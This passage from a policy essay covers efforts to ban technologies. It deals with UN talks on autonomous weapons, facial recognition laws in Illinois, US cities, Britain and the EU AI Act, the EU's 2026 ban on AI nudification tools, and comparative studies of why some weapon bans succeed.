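American officials argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair. The American guidelines on gene splicing were easy to update for the same reason. But scientists who broke those guidelines could lose their grants, and no comparable penalty would deter an army.

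Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and has argued that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its objection to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates never adopted an agenda. They reached their compromise after four in the morning on 21 November, after arguing for hours over a few words, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

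Under the decision, the experts must write the instrument itself, not just list its elements as before, and recommend whether it should be binding. The decision does not use the word "negotiate", and the experts must also work by consensus, so any member can still prevent a treaty in 2028. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The praise and the criticism are both accurate, because after thirteen years governments have moved from discussing a text to drafting one, but the countries with the most advanced weapons have promised nothing.

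### Repeating Ottawa

Some observers and former military officials now say governments should prepare to leave the consensus forum, as they did over mines. The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are probably numerous enough to write a good one. It might also restrain some countries that don't join, since the United States largely stopped using mines without joining the Ottawa Treaty.

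But most armies that gave up landmines already knew how useful mines were and could do without them. Nobody yet knows how much an army would lose by renouncing autonomous weapons against an enemy that has them, and governments will be reluctant to assume the loss would be small. Countries near Russia have just left the landmine treaty because Russia was not bound by it, and they are unlikely to join another treaty that does not bind Russia. Compliance would also be harder to check, because doctors can recognise a mine injury but cannot tell from a drone injury whether the drone had an operator. A treaty among willing countries would still settle the law for its members and discourage exports, but it would do little about the armies that worry campaigners most.

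### What the United States and China have put in writing

The United States and China have discussed the subject separately, in talks between their leaders. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments affirmed in published statements that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were not treaties, and they required no change because both governments already reserved that decision for people, but it is useful to have the promise in writing.

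President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI. China's published account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase is not specific to weapons.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if both leaders agreed to it, "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour, one who has twelve seconds, or one who turned on the system the day before.

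## Facial recognition and other prohibited AI practices, 2008 to 2026

When a London police camera van flags a passer-by, an officer compares the person's face with the matched image and decides whether to stop them. Such human involvement is already routine in facial recognition, while diplomats are still debating it for weapons. But lawmakers disagree about whether the police should use facial recognition at all. Illinois has required companies to obtain consent for it since 2008. Several American cities banned government use from 2019, while British police expanded their use under general laws. The European Union banned some uses in 2024, and in 2026 it added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

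### From one face to a crowd

Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. It reports a match when the score passes a threshold that the operator sets. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones.

One-to-one matching checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. A search of stored images compares one picture, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots. Live scanning compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. Mistakes multiply with the number of comparisons:

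expected false matches = faces × entries on the list × false-match rate.

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. A stranger who picks up a locked phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A search of ten million mugshots will produce about ten wrong candidates. If 60,000 people walk past a camera linked to a watchlist of 10,000, the software makes 600 million comparisons and raises about 600 false alarms.

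Live systems therefore need a much stricter threshold. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police's live system on about 400 volunteers. At the recommended setting, with a watchlist of 10,000, the system recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers who were on the list, and the laboratory expected one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by. At those rates, in a crowd of 60,000 that included ten wanted people, the police would get about nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

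In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones, although the most accurate algorithms showed little difference.

### Consent and lawsuits in Illinois

Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2007, and its customers in Illinois did not know who might end up with their prints. The state passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Legislators noted that a person can replace a stolen identity number but not a finger or a face, and that nobody fully understood the technology's consequences.

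The act requires a company to explain in writing what it is collecting and get written consent before it scans anyone's fingerprint or face. It cannot sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one. Government agencies are exempt, so the law does little to restrain the police directly.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Facebook, which had used facial recognition to suggest names for people in photographs, paid $650 million to settle a case, and in November 2021 it said it would delete more than a billion face templates. Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a search engine for faces. In a 2022 settlement it agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide,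 and to Illinois police for five years.

For some products the consent rule amounts to a ban, because a company cannot get signed consent from everyone in a crowd that its camera records. Sony's robot dog recognises faces, so the company did not sell it in Illinois.

The private lawsuits exposed companies to such large potential damages that the legislature stepped in to limit them. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. If an employer had not obtained consent, a worker who clocked in and out with a fingerprint on 250 days would have 500 claims, worth at least $500,000 in total. White Castle, a hamburger chain with about 9,500 affected workers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 Illinois kept the consent requirement but amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation, which reduced that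 worker's minimum claim to $1,000.

### Bans in American cities

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Supporters cited false matches and the danger that people would avoid protests if officials could identify everyone there. The police said they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, so the ban required little change. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

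Most of these rules applied to city employees, not companies. San Francisco soon had to amend its ban because officials carried phones that unlocked with facial recognition. The ban also covered this one-to-one matching, which checks a face against a single person's stored data, though hardly anyone had wanted to prohibit it.

Several bans did not last:

| Place | Original rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
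| Virginia | From July 2021, local police needed the legislature's express permission | A 2022 law permitted searches of stored images, with an accuracy standard, but not live tracking |
| New Orleans | Ban from December 2020 | In July 2022 the council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes |
| California | Three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras | The moratorium expired at the start of 2023 |

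Rising violent crime was the main public reason for the reversals. New Orleans had one of the country's highest murder rates and was short of police officers. Supporters also argued that the software had improved since 2019. Virginia addressed some of the original objections by requiring systems to score at least 98 per cent in NIST's tests and barring officers from treating a match alone as grounds for arrest.

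New York State, by contrast, adopted a moratorium on facial recognition in schools in 2020 that gave officials time for a study. The study concluded in 2023 that the risks might outweigh the benefits, noting that most school shooters in recent decades had been current students, whom a camera would not be set up to flag. The state then made the ban on facial recognition permanent and let each district decide about fingerprint readers. This is one of the few moratoriums in which lawmakers used the pause as Fisher recommended in arguing for waiting.

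### Police cameras in Britain

British police began using live facial recognition in the 2010s without a law written for it, relying on their general duty to prevent crime together with data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The judges did not object to live facial recognition in principle, so police forces wrote more detailed policies and continued using it.

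London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. It reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten errors are too few to measure bias precisely. The error rate is far lower than in the force's early trials, when researchers from the University of Essex watched six deployments and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The count of false alerts excludes wanted people the cameras missed, and the number of arrests does not show whether crime fell.

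Searches of stored images have received less attention but may be the greater problem. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that searches the national police database. At one setting, it wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold for a match, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The police both use the software and set its threshold, and their leaders reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were losing leads.

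That month the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law. It proposed to require higher-level authorisation for uses that intrude more on people's privacy, and to create a single body to set standards and check compliance. It also asked whether police should reserve some uses for serious crimes, and whether the law should cover software that infers emotions or recognises people by their walk. In January 2026, before any new law was in place, ministers announced an increase from 10 camera vans to 50.

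### Effects on crime, mistakes and evasion

Evidence that facial recognition reduces crime comes mainly from comparisons of cities that adopted it at different times. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other violent crime fell in cities that adopted the technology, relative to cities without it, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violence. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which compared 1,136 cities at a single point in time, had found larger racial disparities in arrests where police used the technology. The later study has a better design because it follows cities over time, but police departments that buy new software may also improve in other ways that affect crime. Neither study examined what happens after a ban.

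New Orleans provides a small test of how much its ban had hindered policing. In the first year or so after the council relaxed the rule, police carried out 15 searches, according to records that journalists obtained. Nine found nobody, three of the other six identified the wrong person, and the searches led to one arrest. That is little benefit from a change the council had justified by citing a murder crisis, though the city also limited the searches to serious cases and had trained examiners review them.

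The worst documented errors have come from searches of stored images. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. By early 2025 journalists had found at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, and in each case officers had skipped basic checks. Detroit agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. This rule should prevent most of these arrests if officers look for independent evidence rather than merely showing the matched photograph to a witness.

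Officers also evade bans. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them since 2019, without success, and that police in Austin, Texas, had obtained at least 13 from a neighbouring force. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras since 2023, although the relaxed rule did not permit live tracking. At least 34 arrests followed. Bans on official use are hard to enforce when a neighbouring force or a private group can run the search and officers need not mention where a tip came from. Evasion is easy, but each instance does much less harm than the disasters in the worked comparison of bans and permits.

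### The practices that the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to risk. Article 5 bans practices that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes in *Prohibited practices* as inherently violating fundamental rights and EU values. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The table follows the current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

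| Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
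| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras | No listed exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety purposes |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police uses |
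| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Depends on purpose and safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Lawful activities such as police investigations |

Most of these bans are harder to apply than a 400-gramme limit on a bullet. A company's lawyer must decide whether an advertisement is "deceptive", whether it impairs a customer's decision and how much harm would follow. The German regulator therefore requires a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding. The social-scoring rule allows ordinary credit checks, because a lender may treat a borrower less favourably on relevant and proportionate grounds.

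The act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the protocol on blinding lasers, it does not ban transfers abroad, so a European company can still export AI that it may not sell at home.

### Live identification by police

Live scanning has the most detailed rules in Article 5. The general ban covers police use of remote biometric identification in public places when capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so police cannot escape it by waiting a minute before running the comparison. Three purposes are exempt:

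- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes on a separate list, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

Suppose police want to use facial recognition to look for an abducted child at a railway station. Their country must first have passed a law that allows this use and sets out the procedure. The force must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. It must then ask a judge or an independent authority for permission, which can cover only the time, place and people strictly necessary. The police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking.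 Afterwards the force must notify two regulators, and the Commission receives annual reports.

In an emergency, the police can start using the software before they have permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police can also postpone registration in an emergency, but not the rights assessment. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the software's output.

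Article 5 is therefore a ban with a permit system inside it. Police may not use live identification, whatever precautions they take, unless their country passes a law allowing it. Where such a law exists, they work under a permit-and-mitigate regime in which judges grant the permits. Governments may choose stricter rules but not looser ones. The EU differs from Britain mainly in requiring legislation first. British police forces began using live identification before Parliament had considered it.

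The line between live facial recognition and later image searches is weak. In March 2025 Hungary extended police use of facial recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act because attending a march is not among the serious crimes it lists. But the Act's ban on live use does not apply if officers film a crowd and search the images well after the event. The prospect of being identified a week later may still deter people from attending, just as live identification would.

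### Why other biometrics became high-risk

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live identification in public places and for tight limits on later searches. National governments wanted their police to keep using both live identification and later searches. The compromise of December 2023 severely restricted live use and classed most other remote identification as high-risk, meaning developers may sell a system if they meet requirements on testing, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

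The distinction between live scanning and later searches reflected differences in risk and benefit as well as bargaining. Live scanning examines thousands of people not suspected of anything, and officers have only moments to check a match before the person walks away. A detective searching for one suspect from a burglary video can take a week to look for other evidence. Such searches also solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, so banning them would sacrifice more benefits than banning live scanning. When deciding whether to add a use to the act's high-risk list, the Commission must similarly consider its benefits, the likely scale of harm, how easily people can reverse that harm and whether other laws already deal with it.

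One-to-one checks raise fewer concerns because the person is usually present and wants the match to succeed. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that draft Commission guidance may leave systems such as Apple's Face ID outside the high-risk category.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will require police to obtain authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, for many searches of stored images, which are more common than live scanning. Until then, the ban on live scanning applies but the authorisation requirement does not, although data protection law still limits searches of stored images.

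### The ban on sexual imagery without consent

The same law that delayed the high-risk rules added two bans, including one on AI nudification tools. Around the start of 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to generate thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Many smaller websites already sold the same service. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include this ban, which national governments first introduced in their negotiating position of March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

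The first ban covers AI that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. A provider breaks either ban by offering a system intended to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce that material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

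The second route makes the rule partly a safety standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as removing harmful images from training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The standard will therefore rise as filters improve, without lawmakers having to vote again.

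| Case | Position under the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Website built to undress people without their consent | Banned |
| General image generator that readily makes such images and has poor safeguards | Banned |
| General image generator with up-to-date safeguards that a few users get round | Allowed, if the provider takes reasonable steps to correct the misuse |
| Tool for making intimate images of consenting adults | Allowed, with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent |
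| Brightening an existing nude photograph | Allowed for adults, because it does not increase exposure |
| Company that deliberately uses a lawful tool to make forbidden images | Use banned, whatever the tool's safeguards |

These rules are separate from the EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models. They do not cover everyone who misuses a tool, because the act's duties on users exclude people acting privately. For example, those duties do not apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph at home, though the teenager may still be breaking criminal law.

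### The lawmakers' reasons and the objections

Parliament and the governments called such imagery sexual violence, mainly against women, and cited lasting psychological harm and the scale that AI makes possible. They also wanted clear duties for companies. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty" before the ban. Existing law mostly dealt with publication and privacy, and often applied after an image had begun circulating.

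For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. These counts combine different kinds of exposure. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while other members had pages linking their portraits to undressing tools or only traces in search results. The audit still supports the case for acting before publication, because many of the sites are small and offshore, and the existing system relies on victims to find the images.

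European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, accepted that the harm was real but opposed how lawmakers addressed it. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the network and eight partner organisations warned that broad ideas of intimacy could lead companies to block consensual adult content, sexual health information and research. They also argued that a provider should not be liable merely because somebody can trick a general-purpose system into ignoring its safeguards.

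The final text partly addresses this by permitting consensual images, medical uses and non-realistic art, and by requiring only reasonable precautions. Parliament and the governments argued that these limits made the restriction on free expression proportionate. But companies that face a large fine for allowing too much, and none for blocking too much, have a reason to filter lawful material. How much they filter will depend on the guidelines and the first cases.

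The disagreement is greater over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of these models, while EDRi wants to protect open-source developers from liability for what others do. The amendment takes a middle position. Under it, corrective measures are judged partly by how the provider released the system, which matters because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

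EDRi's complaint about procedure is stronger. The AI Act already had a yearly process for reviewing the prohibited list, but lawmakers inserted the new bans into a package intended to simplify the rules, without full consultation. EDRi also noted that the package delayed other protections and left emotion recognition legal in policing and migration. Lawmakers had reason to act quickly on the images after the Grok scandal, but they could have done so without postponing the high-risk rules in the same vote.

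### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December the Commission sent requests for information about the spread of undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It sent them under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the new ban, and victims can complain or go to court. The guidelines for applying it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

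*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. Together, the ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Some countries were not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, and that Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

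Under the AI Act, violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For small companies the lower of the two limits applies, so a site with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. Even that may be hard to collect from an anonymous operator abroad. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total for scraping faces, but the company has disputed their jurisdiction and largely not paid. Pressure on app stores, search engines and payment firms may therefore achieve more than fining the websites.

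Regulators must also prove that a site's safeguards are inadequate. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a fictitious woman, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content. Without requiring payment, eight began undressing the woman and six displayed a nude result. But the ban protects identifiable people, so a site could argue that it would have blocked a photograph of a real person. Most of the sites seemed to rely on users ticking a box confirming they had consent. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or letting testers legally use real pictures donated by volunteers.

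## Which features went with bans: the comparative studies

European lawmakers banned AI undressing tools within a year of the Grok scandal, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without banning any. Researchers have compared earlier cases to find out why some technologies are easier to ban than others. Most study weapons, because governments have tried to ban so many, and several wanted to predict what would happen to autonomous weapons or AI in general.

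### Do bans only postpone?

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a blog post from about 2006 on The Technium, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that hardly any ban lasts and that prohibitions are "in effect postponements". He looked for every large-scale prohibition of the past thousand years, meaning an official order against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about 40. Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century and Ming China outlawed ocean-going exploration ships for three centuries, but few other bans lasted as long. When he plotted each ban's length against the year it began, the recent ones were shorter, which he attributed to the faster pace of technology.

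His chart includes only bans that had ended, and that alone would make newer bans look shorter. A ban from 1500 could appear with any length up to about 500 years, but a ban from 1990 could appear only if it had ended by 2006, after at most 16 years. The bans on germ weapons and blinding lasers are missing from the chart because they are still in force.

Kelly's argument that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another has better support. The New York team that made an embryo by mitochondrial donation, for example, transferred it to the womb in Mexico. Kelly also accepts that delay can be useful, either in itself, as it is to the Amish, or because a better replacement may appear in the meantime, which is roughly what happened with CFCs. He denies only that a ban can eliminate something people think is morally wrong.

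### Traits of the weapon

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews the legal history of thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs. Watts wanted to see how much the weapons' own traits had affected the outcome of efforts to regulate them, and he settled on six traits.

A weapon's effectiveness matters most to whether it can be banned. A ban is especially hard if the weapon can reach enemies nothing else can reach, or can win a war. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach enemies in bunkers, so armies kept them despite the terrible burns they cause, and accepted limits only on their use near civilians. Gas also gets into bunkers, but the wind can blow it back onto the army using it. Armies are more willing to give up weapons they have not yet deployed, and weapons that cause wounds ordinary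 medicine cannot treat, such as those that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect. Notoriety, which campaigners can create, also helps a ban. Novelty can help or hinder one. Governments quickly accepted limits on bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.

The evidence for Watts's sixth trait, disruptiveness, is mixed. A church council banned the crossbow in 1139, probably because it threatened mounted nobles, but soldiers kept using it. Watts infers from this and similar failures that weapons that upset the established order are hard to regulate. But poison has killed many rulers, and the ban on it is among the oldest and most stable. He answers that poison disrupts politics rather than battles. That may be true, but if he can add a distinction whenever a case doesn't fit, the cases don't test his theory. He concedes that politics, timing and personalities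 may matter more than any trait of the weapon, and that a weapon that is hard to ban can still be restricted.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) combined his traits with eight factors of her own to make a list of twelve. She argues that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, familiar, unlikely to disrupt society or warfare, not yet adopted by any army, and replaceable by other means. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, if states have regulated similar weapons before, and if the public is alarmed. The other three conditions are committed governments, a clear and narrow scope, and violations that others can identify. Blinding lasers met most of these conditions, while autonomous weapons met one, an active civil society. Defining autonomous weapons was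 a particular problem. Crootof had complained earlier that year, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), that nobody had offered a coherent definition for the law of war.

Crootof was replying to Human Rights Watch, which had presented the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Its memorandum listed concerns that both weapons raise: they offend the public conscience, endanger civilians, could spread to reckless users and leave the law unclear. The group accepted that autonomous weapons, unlike lasers, could revolutionise war, but thought this made a ban more urgent. Both could be right, since Human Rights Watch was arguing about what governments ought to do and Crootof about what they would agree to.

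Her score of one out of twelve is less decisive than it looks, because a weapon that works poorly is also easy to replace and unlikely to disrupt anything, so three of the twelve factors largely measure the same thing. She also doesn't weight the factors. Her prediction has held. Watts (2016) applied his traits to these weapons in *Autonomous weapons* and expected no widely ratified treaty in the near future, and his prediction has held too. But governments never ban most weapons, so someone who knew nothing about autonomous weapons could have made the same forecast.

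### Desirable and feasible bans

The widest survey of weapons is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Lamberth, two researchers at a Washington think tank. It covers attempts at control from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter smaller bombs. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban succeeds only if it is both desirable and feasible. States want a ban when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. A ban is feasible when the rule is clear, armies are able to follow it, each side can see what the other is doing, and few countries have to agree.

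The survey's best example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but nuclear states keep them because they are uniquely powerful. Gas has some military use, since even the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, but most armies have decided that it is not worth the suffering and the retaliation. The survey also suggests that complete bans hold better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. For example, limits on submarines and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference to whether it held.

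The finding about complete bans depends on what counts as complete. The cluster munitions treaty forbids their use "under any circumstances", but its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can both self-destruct and self-deactivate. Australia had insisted on wording that exempted one of its artillery shells. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that the detailed terms are more complicated, but if exceptions in those terms don't count, almost any successful compromise can pass for a complete ban. Weighing a weapon's horror against its value can also become circular, because researchers judge both after seeing the result.

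The same case can support opposite conclusions. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a January 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, drew on the 1996 landmine rules to argue that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Scharre and Lamberth call the same convention's rules on mines and incendiaries "a miserable failure" because many armies ignored them. The comment considered which rules powerful armies would accept, whereas Scharre and Lamberth judged rules by what soldiers then did.

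### Technologies that nobody built

A study of bans misses technologies that people dropped without one. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples such as radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network, and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect radio communications. States considered or started about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that armies used and forget those that never got past the design stage.

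Maas associates restraint with a long and uncertain development path that yields nothing to sell along the way, with control by a single institution, and with public aversion. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. His cases are hard to interpret because the motives for stopping varied. Treaties or public pressure ended some projects, but others stopped because they were expensive, redundant or caught up in a bureaucratic feud. His account of early electric cars, which he says lost to petrol cars because drivers found petrol more masculine, doesn't mention the poor range of their batteries. Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

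The research group AI Impacts tried to answer the objection that people give up only what they do not want. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The project's definition is an improvement because it excludes useless technologies. But it also excludes the temptations people gave in to, and nobody can learn what makes restraint likely without studying those cases too.

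*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post by a researcher who worked on such cases, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because many countries can copy a finished design but few have the capital, skills and legal stability to innovate. It adds that countries that flout international norms tend not to attract innovators. This argument fits heritable genome editing fairly well. The Soviet germ weapons programme is an exception, because it innovated while breaking a treaty.

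Writers on AI use nuclear technology as a case more than any other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. She accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is general-purpose, hard to detect and largely in private hands. But she argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts, helps them see what would not work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her review includes only works that made recommendations for AI, so it leaves out any author who studied the comparison and found nothing to recommend. All 43 works also rely on the same nuclear history, so they cover only one case.

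### Seventeen decisions and seven features

The table compares seventeen decisions, from explosive bullets to autonomous weapons, on the seven features. The entries describe each technology as it was around the time of the decision. A question mark means the evidence is mixed or informed people disagreed.

| Decision | Irreversible harm | Harm inseparable from use | Low value or good substitutes | Clear definition | Detectable violations | Little existing investment | Moral revulsion |
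|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868: banned | Yes: death or maiming | ? Also meant for wagons | Yes: plain bullets disabled men | Yes: under 400 grammes | ? Armies traded accusations | Yes: barely in service | ? Not extended to colonial wars |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899: banned for five years | Yes: death | ? Depends on the target | ? Nobody knew yet | Yes: anything dropped from balloons | Yes: visible from the ground | Yes: no aeroplanes yet | ? Some fear for civilians |
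| Gas shells, 1899: banned | Yes: death | Yes: gassing was their sole object | ? Untried in battle | Yes: though too narrow | Yes: victims show it | Yes: not widely deployed | ? Old horror of poison |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968: banned for most states | Yes: destroyed cities | Yes: the blast is the purpose | No: unmatched power | Yes: needs fissile material | ? Hidden plants escaped | ? True outside five states | ? Dread, but five kept theirs |
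| Nuclear reactors, 1968: allowed with inspection | ? Depends on the accident | No: most run safely | No: major source of power | Yes: needs fissile material | Yes: large, fixed sites | No: industry under way | ? Varied by country |
| Germ weapons, 1972: banned | Yes: nobody can recall an epidemic | Yes: disease is the purpose | ? Officials thought so | ? Purpose is hard to prove | No: Soviet programme stayed hidden | No: large American plant | Yes: long taboo on poison |
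| Gene splicing, 1976: allowed with containment | ? Feared epidemic | No: barriers could hold | No: great promise for medicine | Yes: joined DNA | ? Few laboratories, little inspection | Yes: no products yet | ? Alarm in some towns |
| CFCs, 1987–92: production banned | ? Ozone recovers over decades | Yes: the gas leaks eventually | Yes: once substitutes appeared | Yes: listed chemicals | Yes: measurable in air | No: worldwide industry | No: familiar household product |
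| Asbestos, 1991 and 1997: ban struck down in America, adopted in France | Yes: fatal cancers | ? Courts disagreed | ? Doubts about brakes | Yes: known minerals | Yes: laboratories can identify it | No: large industry | No: ordinary building material |
| Chemical weapons, 1993: banned | Yes: death | Yes: poisoning is the purpose | ? Masks reduce the effect | Yes: purpose, backed by lists | ? Large stocks, not small ones | No: over 70,000 tonnes | Yes: memory of the trenches |
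| Blinding lasers, 1995: banned | Yes: no cure for a burned retina | Yes: built to blind | Yes: other weapons sufficed | Yes: permanent, unaided eye | ? Victims cannot tell the purpose | Yes: none in general service | Yes: dread of blindness |
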